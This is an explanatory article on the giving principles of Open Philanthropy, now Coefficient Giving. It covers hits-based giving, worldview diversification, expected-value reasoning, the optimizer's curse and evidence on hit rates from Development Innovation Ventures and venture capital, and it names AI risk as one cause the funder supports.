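# Hits-based giving and worldview diversification: the reasoning behind Open Philanthropy's bet on AI risk

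## The funder, its donors and the basic ideas

Coefficient Giving is an American philanthropic funder and adviser that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directs donors' money to global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research, housing reform and pandemic preparedness, and since 2015 it has also funded work on the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Two principles, hits-based giving and worldview diversification, shape how it spends. Both come from essays that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016.

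### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell researches charities in depth and recommends those that save or improve the most lives per dollar. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and wanted advice on giving away their fortune. Most people told them to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far", Tuna recalled in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy.

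They went to GiveWell instead, and the two organizations began a joint project called GiveWell Labs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell planned to devote about a quarter of its research time to the project, which would consider any giving opportunity. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019. The two organizations remain connected through their boards. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, according to a GiveWell (2017) page last updated in December 2025, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's board.

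Good Ventures has no staff of its own. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It researched causes and recommended grants, while the foundation made the final decisions on how to divide its capital. Outsiders tended to treat the two as one organisation, which became less accurate as other donors joined. A fund to reduce lead poisoning, for example, raised over $125 million from about a dozen partners. The new name, Coefficient Giving, was meant to show that the organisation now advises many donors, and its programmes became funds that any of those donors can join. The mission and the two principles did not change.

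Karnofsky, a former chief executive, left in April 2024. Alexander Berger, the current chief executive, helped start GiveWell Labs in 2011 and spent most of the following years on global health and wellbeing. He wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he was glad colleagues worked on AI but at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. Many early staff, including Karnofsky, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible.

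Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year and over 50% more than in 2024. Over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly 80% came from Tuna and Moskovitz. The Semafor editor Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that by September 2026 the organisation was on track to give $2 billion that year.

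Cumulative totals are less certain. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Smith's figure ten months later was $7 billion, and an undated Coefficient Giving press page lists over $8 billion since 2014. The reported pace of giving does not readily explain the gap between the first two figures, so they may count different things.

### Expected value and what a dollar buys

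A grant's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky compares two hypothetical grants of $1 million each. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value is also (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500. A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either grant, even though the second will probably accomplish nothing.

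The rule removes the objection that long shots usually fail, but it does not favour them. Whether real long shots offer enough upside to beat safer grants is a separate question, and in practice nobody can calculate the expected value of most grants with any precision.

Cost-effectiveness is the good that a grant does per dollar. GiveWell's *How We Work* (2023) compares a programme that saves a life for $50,000 with one that does so for $5,000, which is roughly GiveWell's estimate for its top charities. A donor who picks the second does ten times as much good with the same gift. Comparing a life saved with a higher income is less straightforward, and a funder that supports both kinds of work needs some exchange rate between them.

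Coefficient Giving compares its global health and wellbeing grants using a common unit of value. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving $1 to a person who earns $50,000 a year. A 1% rise in income counts as equally valuable to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 units to a person who earns $500 a year. A year of healthy life counts for about 100,000 units. The organisation also sets a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will usually make a grant. The bar is currently around 2,000 units per dollar, which is equivalent to a year of healthy life for every $50.

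One of Open Philanthropy's simplified examples combines expected value and cost-effectiveness. A team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner does good only if regulators validate its accuracy, national authorities then use it in countries where lead paint is a serious danger, and those authorities then get lead out of the paint on sale. Staff estimate a probability for each step, multiply them together, and conclude that the project would on average cut the world's lead burden by 0.16%. That is worth about 2.3 billion units, or 23,000 years of healthy life. The grant would therefore produce roughly 6,500 units per dollar, or a healthy year for about $15, which is more than three times the bar.

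All of those probabilities are judgements, and the organisation says its estimates are uncertain. For goals such as reducing the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe, it mostly does without such calculations. Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal analysis of single grants less illuminating in these cases, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. AI risk presents the same difficulty, because nobody can measure how much safer a grant has made the world in the way they can measure lead in children's blood.

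How much good a dollar does also depends on how much money a cause already has. Funders normally take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar tends to do less good than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. If $10 million did ten units of good, $100 million would do twenty, so the extra $90 million would do only a ninth as much good per dollar as the first $10 million. Karnofsky saw little sign of this drop in cash transfers to the global poor, where there is nearly always another poor household to pay.

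### Choosing causes

Before it compares grants, the organisation chooses which problems to work on at all, and it regards this as the most important decision a philanthropist makes. It judges causes by three tests, which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness:

- Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Factory farming scores high because the animals living in miserable conditions on such farms outnumber the human population.
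- Neglectedness is how little attention and money a problem gets from others. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding, which makes tuberculosis the more neglected of the two by a factor of about twelve per death.
- Tractability is whether more money can bring real progress. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

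A cause need not do equally well on all three tests. Coefficient Giving now gives importance considerably more weight than it did a decade ago and tractability somewhat less, because it found tractability hard to predict. Its standard example is housing. Earlier reformers had repeatedly failed to relax American zoning laws, so a funder that insisted on visible tractability would probably have stayed away. Open Philanthropy began funding activists for the cause in 2015, and a decade later groups it had supported helped win a Californian law permitting blocks of flats near busy public transport.

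Open Philanthropy took up AI risk for similar reasons. "Risk from advanced AI" here chiefly means events that, in the terms of Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, could cause extraordinary harm or permanently curtail humanity's potential. People might use capable systems to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The systems might also be misaligned, acting in ways their developers did not intend. Coefficient Giving pays for tests of dangerous capabilities, research and policy work on safeguards, and training for people entering the field. Berger recalled in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when Open Philanthropy started in 2015, very few people were thinking deeply about these dangers, and it was uncertain how much good the money would do. The cause therefore looked extremely important and very neglected, but its tractability was uncertain. The organisation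 also expects companies to underinvest in safety, because they gain the rewards of more capable AI while much of the risk falls on other people.

### Evidence, and doing without it

GiveWell would not have recommended such work to its ordinary donors. Its *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) required top charities to run programmes backed by strong evidence. It also mentioned a second research process with different criteria, which became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky dropped the evidence requirement there. He thought good evidence was valuable but expensive to produce, so a funder who insisted on it would mostly back ideas that others had already explored and paid for. Some work, such as influencing policy, is also hard to test in a way that predicts results.

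Hits-based giving is still selective. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later restatement of the 2016 essay, says that the organisation wants clear goals from its grantees, looks for people with strong track records, and turns a project down if it cannot tell what success would look like. The approach differs from the older GiveWell one in the basis it requires for a grant. Funding a malaria-net charity required rigorous studies showing that nets save lives. In 2015, a funder considering an AI research group could rely only on an argument about what might happen and some confidence in the people involved.

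The contrast has softened on both sides. GiveWell now runs an All Grants Fund for donors who want the highest expected impact and will accept more risk, alongside a fund restricted to its top charities. In 2025, GiveWell directed $303 million, 71% of its total, to programmes other than those of its top charities. Berger once expected the best grants to be either cheap and well proven or very risky with an enormous potential payoff, and thought funders should avoid anything in between. He has since concluded that some outstanding grants do fall in between, in fields such as policy advocacy and scientific research. Coefficient Giving also still funds a large amount of the proven kind of aid that GiveWell recommends.

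### The two principles

A funder that practices hits-based giving chooses grants by expected value. It accepts that most of them may achieve nothing, in the hope that a rare success, or "hit", will be large enough to make up for the failures. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

Under worldview diversification, a funder puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that currently looks best. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the world's poorest people, reducing the suffering of animals or preventing global catastrophes. The shares need not be equal, and Karnofsky left their size open in his original essay.

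A funder could adopt either principle without the other. A foundation that cared only about malaria might still fund an unproven vaccine, and one that split its budget between people and animals might demand rigorous trials for both. Open Philanthropy adopted both principles, and its AI grants depend on both. Hits-based giving allows the organisation to fund AI safety research without strong evidence that the research will work. Worldview diversification guarantees the cause some money even though many thoughtful people find the case for it unconvincing, and it also stops the cause from absorbing the whole budget if those who accept the case find it overwhelming.

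## The argument for funding projects that will probably fail

Karnofsky made the case for hits-based giving in April 2016, in the Open Philanthropy essay that named the approach. His example compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It makes the moral assumption that a funder should care about the average number of deaths prevented and attach no extra value to certainty. It also takes the 10% for granted, though few people can tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in a field with no track record. At 5%, the second grant would prevent 250 deaths on average, and at 1% it would prevent 50.

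Karnofsky gives three reasons to think long shots will often be the better choice: the history of philanthropy, its similarity to venture capital, and donors' independence from voters and shareholders.

### Past successes

In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying agricultural scientists to breed better crops for poor countries. Their work led to the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that by one common estimate saved over a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s the biologist and women's rights activist Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, including a cheque for $40,000. Karnofsky's third example is the conservative donors who spent decades changing the American legal profession. He chose all three for the size of their effects, whether or not they were good. Coefficient Giving's later version of the argument leaves out the conservative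 donors and adds the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine when many scientists were sceptical.

Karnofsky infers that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar. The obvious worry is survivorship bias, since historians write about the donors whose long shots succeeded. Readers can learn from these stories how big a hit can be, but not how many attempts it takes to get one. That number matters because a grant that might prevent 5,000 deaths matches the reliable grant if one in ten such grants succeeds, but does only a quarter as well if one in forty does.

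Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that his examples of success may be cherry-picked. He replies that he was not picking from a huge field, because each of these donors would probably have appeared on a short list of the prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This helps a little, since there cannot have been hundreds of donors like Katharine McCormick funding birth control research in vain. But he was looking for successes across every issue, so the combined list of donors would still be long. In December 2016 Peter Wildeford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

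Credit is also hard to assign. The figure of a billion lives reflects the work of governments, farmers and other scientists too, and someone else might have paid for the crop research a few years later. Karnofsky warns that a grant does little good if it only funds work slightly sooner than another funder would have.

### Freedom from voters and shareholders

Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they do not have to win elections or make a profit, so they can pay for ideas that are unproven, slow or hard to explain. In the podcast episode *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that governments can fund only reasonably sure bets. Berger's account of housing reform in the Stanford Social Innovation Review is one example of this freedom. By the early 2010s academics broadly agreed that zoning laws were pushing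 up rents, but politicians gave reform a low priority because voters were not thinking about it. An early Open Philanthropy grant allowed Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who organised in his spare time, to work on the cause full-time. He later founded the advocacy group California YIMBY.

Governments fund plenty of speculative science, so the contrast is weaker there than in politically awkward fields such as contraception in the 1950s. A donor's freedom to make a bet also doesn't make the bet a good one, and nobody can stop the mistakes of a donor who is accountable to no one. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he worried about making errors nobody dared to point out, and he repeated an old joke that a philanthropist never again tells a bad joke, because everyone laughs regardless.

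Coefficient Giving now adds that the best remaining opportunities tend to look strange, since the obvious ones probably already have funders. This is plausible, but other funders may have had good reasons to pass over a strange idea.

### The comparison with venture capital

Venture capitalists invest in many young companies, expecting most to fail, and make most of their money from a few. Karnofsky cites "Black Swan Farming", a 2012 essay on this pattern by the start-up investor Paul Graham. Like an investor, a philanthropist divides a fixed sum among projects with very different possible outcomes. Karnofsky thinks the approach may suit philanthropy even better than investing, because a donor can wait longer and does not need the money back.

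The comparison is weakest on feedback. An investor can see whether a start-up's customers are paying, and each time the start-up raises money, new investors put a price on it with their own funds at stake. An investor who backs twenty companies and sees two growing can put another $1 million into each of the two. A donor who backs twenty research groups gets no such price. If the donor can't tell which two are succeeding, giving them another $1 million each may mean giving that much to all twenty, so the donor spends $20 million instead of $2 million and gets less for the money even with the same share of hits.

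An investor can lose only the money invested, but a grant can also do harm, for instance when a clumsy campaign sets back its own cause. If the grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also had a 10% chance of causing 3,000, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 200.

### Rules to drop and rules to keep

Karnofsky then describes rules that he considers sound in most settings but wrong for a hits-based funder. He asks whether each rule would have kept a funder away from the biggest successes imaginable. Requiring strong evidence would have, and so would requiring a high probability of success, which usually takes strong evidence to establish. He wants funders to know what experts think without always deferring to them, because changing expert opinion on an important subject could itself be a hit. But he would take it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience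 of an issue agreed with Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky also accepts controversy, because many hits come from changing social norms or the minds of powerful people. The pill, for example, was highly controversial in its day. He grants that when two camps spend money fighting each other, much of it may go to waste, and that this is a reason to prefer GiveWell's charities.

He also does not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Staff who have to defend a grant in public may avoid good ideas whose merits are hard to summarise. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff argue for grants internally, and other people wrote the public account once decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

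The rule against conflicts of interest was the most delicate one to relax. Program officers are often friends with the people who know a field best, and Karnofsky shared a house with people from effective altruism. He thought excluding such people's ideas could make Open Philanthropy miss some of the few grants that would matter most. Staff still had to tell decision-makers about their connections and look for opposing views.

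Karnofsky's test considers only the good projects that a rule would have blocked. Requiring evidence would have blocked the Green Revolution research, but it would also have blocked an unknown number of useless projects. Suppose a rule screens out one hit worth 100 ordinary grants, along with 200 grants of the same size that achieve nothing. A funder who drops the rule pays for 201 grants and gets the value of 100 ordinary ones.

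The rules he keeps are meant to improve the odds. Staff consider the best plausible case for each grant to judge roughly how important the project is, and the worst to judge how much checking it needs. They should also know a field deeply, including its research, people and other funders, or trust someone who does. Otherwise they will tend to duplicate other donors' work or fund projects those donors sensibly turned down.

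Karnofsky wants few people to make each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but unremarkable. For similar reasons, he prefers backing strong leaders with few or no conditions to hiring unremarkable people to carry out the funder's own plan. In 2016 he and Tuna had to approve every grant, although they hoped to defer more and more to specialists. Coefficient Giving has since let experienced staff approve some grants themselves, and it once approved a proposal in three days. Its staff also forecast how likely grants are to succeed, then track the results. This partly makes up for the lack of market prices, at least where success is visible within a few years.

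To an outsider, a funder who follows these rules may look much like a rich donor backing friends' pet theories. Karnofsky admits that overconfidence is a real danger, and he distinguishes his attitude from arrogance by how the funder behaves. Arrogant people act certain and jump to conclusions. At worst, they excuse deception or coercion because they think their cause is so important. He expects a hits-based funder to be open about its doubts, study the case against its ideas and keep to ordinary ethics, though a funder that does all of this can still choose bad long shots.

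### The optimizer's curse

A funder that chooses grants by expected value will tend to overestimate the ones it chooses. Suppose it assesses three grants that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average and as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The highest of the three estimates will on average be about 0.85 too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It grows with the number of options and the noise in the estimates.

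Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision, even though, as Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, it is a mistake to believe the estimate. But the decision can be wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 programmes, half well studied and half speculative. The true effects had the same spread in both groups, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A funder who ignored the speculative programmes and chose the well-studied one with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives as a funder who chose the highest estimate overall.

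Avoiding explicit calculations does not solve the problem. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that informal comparisons between funding opportunities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

The standard correction combines the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of such a grant before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the formula is:

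corrected value = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × estimate

Here w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance, where variance is the standard deviation squared. Suppose grants of a certain kind do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Staff estimate that a new one will do 10 units per dollar, and the error in their estimate has a standard deviation of 3. Then w = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the corrected value is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 units per dollar.

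Suppose a better-studied grant has an estimate of only 3 and an error of 0.5. Its w is 0.8 and its corrected value is 2.6, which makes it a better choice than the first grant. If more research cut the first grant's error from 3 to 1 and the estimate stayed at 10, its corrected value would rise to 5.5. This is a good argument for Karnofsky's insistence on deep knowledge. His use of the best plausible case is riskier, because the project that seems to have the largest upside may be the one whose upside staff have exaggerated most.

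The size of the correction depends heavily on the shape of the prior. In a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, a true value of 10 is nine standard deviations above the mean, which is practically impossible. The formula therefore attributes nearly all of the estimate to error. Hits-based giving assumes a heavy-tailed distribution, in which enormous successes are rare but do occur.

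A simple way to add such a tail is to assume that 99 grants in 100 follow the original distribution and one is a hit, with a true value of about 10 and the same standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 is then about 57 times as likely to come from a hit as from an ordinary grant. The chance that the new grant is a hit rises from 1% to about 37%, and its corrected value is 4.9 instead of 1.9. If only one grant in 1,000 is a hit, the corrected value drops to 2.3. How far a funder should trust a high estimate therefore depends on how common hits are, which the success stories don't show.

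Errors can have heavy tails too, and titotal notes that this makes the curse worse. Nobody directly observes the true effects of most grants, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread in the estimates is real. For deworming, where the estimated income gains rest mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment, GiveWell makes a blunter adjustment and multiplies the estimated benefit by 0.13.

### Karnofsky's earlier doubts

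Karnofsky had made much of this argument himself. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who ranked charities by rough calculations alone. One of his examples was a beer-rating website that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for charities, using the same weighting as the formula above.

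Karnofsky applied this correction to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. On a naive calculation, paying is the right choice, because a large enough threat outweighs any improbability. Karnofsky assumed a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a standard error equal to the size of the claim. A claim of size X then has a corrected value of X / (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100, so a more extravagant unsupported claim counts for less. He also had real donors in mind, including those who held that charities working against human extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

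The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that this was an objection to raw estimates, and that maximising a properly calculated expected value was still the right goal. Ord also denied that a normal or log-normal prior suited cases like the mugging. Karnofsky thought such a prior was a reasonable approximation and said most of his argument did not depend on it.

Ord's first point helps reconcile the 2011 essay with the 2016 one. A 90% chance of failure is not a reason to reject a grant if there are good grounds for believing it has a 10% chance of success. The change in practice was still large, because in 2011 GiveWell generally preferred strong evidence of a large benefit to weak evidence of a far larger one.

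Karnofsky came closer to reconciling the two positions in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step of a single argument and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of the less certain ones. In his example, a sequence thinker compares a vaccination charity with one that does research towards space colonisation. She cuts the estimated value of the space charity by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95% again. This leaves one eight-thousandth of the original figure, but the space charity still ranks higher. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity and chooses vaccines, which have a better track record and more support from experts.

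Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for actual decisions. One overlooked step can invalidate a long argument, and people who know little about a subject should doubt that they have found an unusually good opportunity everyone else has missed. Applied strictly, this reasoning would rule out most long shots. He made an exception for new ideas that are probably wrong but may contain something important. They deserve some money if the bet helps people test and improve them without interfering with more promising bets. He gave GiveWell as an example. Its early estimates of the cost of saving a life were too optimistic, but donors who followed its advice helped it grow into a better organisation. Such a grant can be worthwhile even if the original estimate was wrong, as long as the recipients learn from their mistakes.

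Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed Karnofsky on his podcast, objected in the comments that cluster thinking may improve the typical result but lower the average. He suggested that it fails less often, but in the cases where the most good was possible. Karnofsky disagreed. His essay had given the example of a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping from a height, who should distrust the argument however large the promised benefit. A funder seeking the highest average result has to decide which view is right. Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments will make it miss some of its best grants if its staff can recognise real hits, but will save it a great deal of money if the most exciting estimates are mostly the ones with the largest errors.

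## Evidence that a few grants do most of the good

Karnofsky's success stories cannot show how often long shots succeed. A better test is to examine everything a funder paid for and see which parts did the most good. One such test covers Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a small fund that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) opened in 2010.

### Development Innovation Ventures

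DIV took proposals from anyone with a new way of helping people in poor countries. It gave up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a test and up to $15 million to expand something that had worked. The economist Michael Kremer, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize, and three colleagues studied its first 43 awards, which went to 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012.

Kremer (2023) describes the method in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*. The researchers multiplied the number of people an innovation had reached by the net benefit per person. They then credited DIV with a share of the total benefit equal to its share of the money spent developing the innovation.

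Nine of the 41 innovations reached more than a million people, and five of those had good enough data to estimate the dollar value of their benefits. The five were affordable glasses, water-treatment dispensers, software for community health workers, digital attendance monitoring in Indian clinics, and stickers urging Kenyan minibus passengers to speak up about reckless driving. By 2019 they had produced $281 million in benefits. The whole portfolio had cost $16 million, including administration, so its benefits were about 17 times its cost even if the other 36 innovations achieved nothing.

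The glasses illustrate the calculation. A trial had found that they raised tea pickers' productivity by 22%, and the researchers halved this to be cautious. People in 43 countries had received 6.8 million pairs. DIV's $430,000 was 5% of the development money, so it got credit for 5% of the benefits, or $31.8 million. It got credit for only $2.6 million from the stickers. The other three accounted for almost $247 million, or 88% of the total.

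The 17-to-1 figure is weak evidence of concentration because it is a minimum by design, counting the other 36 innovations as zero without measuring them. The number of people reached is more direct evidence. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, the five innovations benefited over 75 million people. The whole portfolio reached about 99 million, so an eighth of the innovations accounted for roughly three-quarters of the people reached.

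Kremer discloses that he was DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations. He also notes that the method does not show what would have happened without DIV. The five innovations would still cover the portfolio's cost if DIV's real contribution were only 6% of what the method credits to it. But covering the cost is a low standard for a donor, because giving a dollar to a poor household already does about a dollar of good.

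Kevin Starr of Mulago, a funder of the dispensers, accepts in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that DIV's return was high, but he doubts that all of its successes spread. The attendance system's 1.8 million people were only the population covered by the pilot, which later ended. The dispensers levelled off at about four million users, though he had hoped for tens of millions. The stickers failed in trials in Tanzania and Uganda, which casts some doubt on the original finding that they cut accidents by 25%.

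DIV also relied on evidence more than Karnofsky's approach requires. Kremer (2024) reports that 63% of the innovations with an earlier randomised trial behind them reached a million people, compared with 12% of the rest. In a portfolio of 41 with nine successes, those percentages fit five out of eight and four out of 33. On those counts, a funder that insisted on a prior trial, the rule Karnofsky wanted to drop, would have missed four of the nine successes but avoided 29 of the 32 innovations that did not reach a million people. The numbers are small, and ideas that have already had a trial may be further along.

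A second fund, the Global Innovation Fund, has used much the same method on itself. Its *Social Rate of Return* (2023) values five of its 38 early innovations and finds that their benefits covered the whole portfolio's $99 million cost about five times over. A radio campaign on family planning accounted for $343 million of the $582 million in benefits credited to the fund. The campaign's large share depends heavily on how the fund divides credit. One Acre Fund, which provides small farmers with supplies, loans and advice, produced more benefit in total ($710 million against $526 million for the campaign). But the Global Innovation Fund took only 10% of the credit for One Acre Fund's work, compared with 65% for the campaign, and it acknowledges that there is no single correct way to divide credit.

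Estimates of DIV's return have changed a lot too. Kremer's team first put it at 5 to 1. The DIV Fund, a non-profit that took over the model after the US government dismantled USAID, now puts its own estimate at 39 to 1 for a larger set of awards. Open Philanthropy supported DIV with a large grant (Cheney 2023, *How USAID’s Development Innovation Ventures plans to spend $45M*).

### Venture capital returns

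Data on venture capital cover far more cases. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, used a commercial database to follow American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested in them produced about half of the gross return. The researchers had to guess what many acquired or dormant companies were worth, but the pattern held under a wide range of guesses.

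These returns are concentrated, but 94% of the start-ups together brought in half the money, so they are less concentrated than in a portfolio where nine in ten grants achieve nothing. A donor whose ordinary grants do no good needs larger hits, or more of them, to match the start-ups' overall performance.

Kerr and colleagues also had records from one successful firm that had invested over $1 billion. Its partners scored each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The partners had already selected these companies, so they may still have been good at rejecting hopeless ones. But they could barely predict which of the companies they funded would succeed, and donors, who get less feedback, probably can't rank their own grants much better.

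Venture capital firms cope with this by starting small. Kerr and colleagues imagine a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose the project has a one in ten chance of passing an early test, and a 10% chance of success if it passes. After passing, it is worth $890 on average (10% of $10,000, minus $110), so the test is worth running if it costs less than a tenth of that, or $89.

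DIV's three tiers are based on the same logic, which works only if the test is informative and the funder is willing to stop funding after a bad result.

### The historical cases and an attempt to count

The evidence behind Karnofsky's three historical cases is much thinner. In his Open Philanthropy essay, he relies on Jonathan Eig's *The Birth of the Pill* for the claim that Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive. If Eig is right, McCormick is the clearest case for crediting a donor, because without her the research would at least have had to wait for another funder.

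For the Green Revolution, Karnofsky cites Wikipedia and a post on HistPhil, a blog about the history of philanthropy that Open Philanthropy supported. Steven Teles argues in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* that the conservative donors could not predict whether their long-term projects would succeed. The change in the legal profession and the donors' contribution to it would be hard to quantify. Karnofsky says his conclusion depends on the three accounts being accurate.

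In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Wildeford proposed replacing such stories with a calculation. One version would have added up the good done by the biggest hits of the ten largest foundations of 1975 to 2000, then divided it by everything those foundations had spent. Wildeford would have found hits-based giving fairly convincing if the result roughly matched the good done per dollar by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households.

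By March 2017 a volunteer had taken on the work, the fee had risen to $2,000, and the plan was now to compare five hits-based aid funders with five that preferred proven programmes. Wildeford and a colleague would judge four grants from each funder without knowing which funder had made them. Half of the 40 grants were to be chosen because they looked especially successful, so this version could have compared the two styles of giving but not measured how often hits occur.

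In August 2017 Wildeford reported that the project was not feasible in its current form. Most of the large foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that existed typically began after 2000. The DIV study came closer to the original idea because a complete list of awards was available.

### Open Philanthropy's own successes

In Berger's 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving claims successes outside AI that include housing reform, a malaria vaccine and campaigns for farm animals. Coefficient Giving made the estimates of their effects itself.

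Housing grants have the most visible results because anyone can check whether a law passed. These results include the Californian law on flats near public transport and City of Yes, a New York zoning reform for which grantees led the campaign, according to the letter. A few small grants made Open Philanthropy the biggest funder of the young housing reform movement. But most of the homes these reforms allow have not been built yet. Coefficient Giving expects the Californian law to allow hundreds of thousands of them, and Berger writes that most of the movement's work is still ahead.

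The numbers for farm animals are much larger and harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving estimates that its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion animals, largely by getting companies to promise better conditions in their supply chains. It projects another 10 billion over the next ten years if the reforms last. These counts don't measure how much each animal's life improved, or how many companies would have changed anyway. Wildeford named cage-free campaigns as a possible hit in 2016. By then they had received $7.2 million, about an eighth of Open Philanthropy's giving outside GiveWell's top charities.

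Open Philanthropy helped pay for late-stage trials of the vaccine, called R21, which is now reaching children in several countries. Berger says in a footnote that Katharine Collins, who co-invented R21 as a graduate student and is now a program officer at Coefficient Giving, deserves far more credit than the later funding. A vaccine in late-stage trials is also a much safer bet than most of the projects Karnofsky had in mind in 2016.

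The letter describes these successes but does not list grants that achieved nothing, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate from it. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger counts the delay in funding work on lead poisoning among the organisation's largest regrets. He also says that its early grants for pandemic preparedness achieved some things, but that the world's response to COVID-19 was still very poor and most of the necessary reforms have not followed.

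### Criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States between 2013 and 2021. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), Nuño Sempere, a researcher who works on forecasting and estimation, reconstructs the spending and the reasoning behind it. Sempere concludes that Open Philanthropy could have done much more good elsewhere and should have noticed sooner.

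Open Philanthropy began its criminal justice programme under a fairly lenient standard of at least $100 of benefit for each dollar it gave. It valued averting a year of prison at $50,000 and a year of jail at $100,000, so it was willing to pay up to $500 to avert a year of prison and $1,000 to avert a year of jail. In 2019 it decided that GiveWell's charities could absorb more money than it had expected, and tentatively raised the bar for new programmes to about $1,000 of benefit per dollar. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the criminal justice programme, said in 2020 that it produced around $250 per dollar by this measure, although she believed the true figure was higher. About half of the programme's $200 million went out after the 2019 reassessment. The last $50 million helped launch Just Impact, an independent organisation that took over the programme in 2021.

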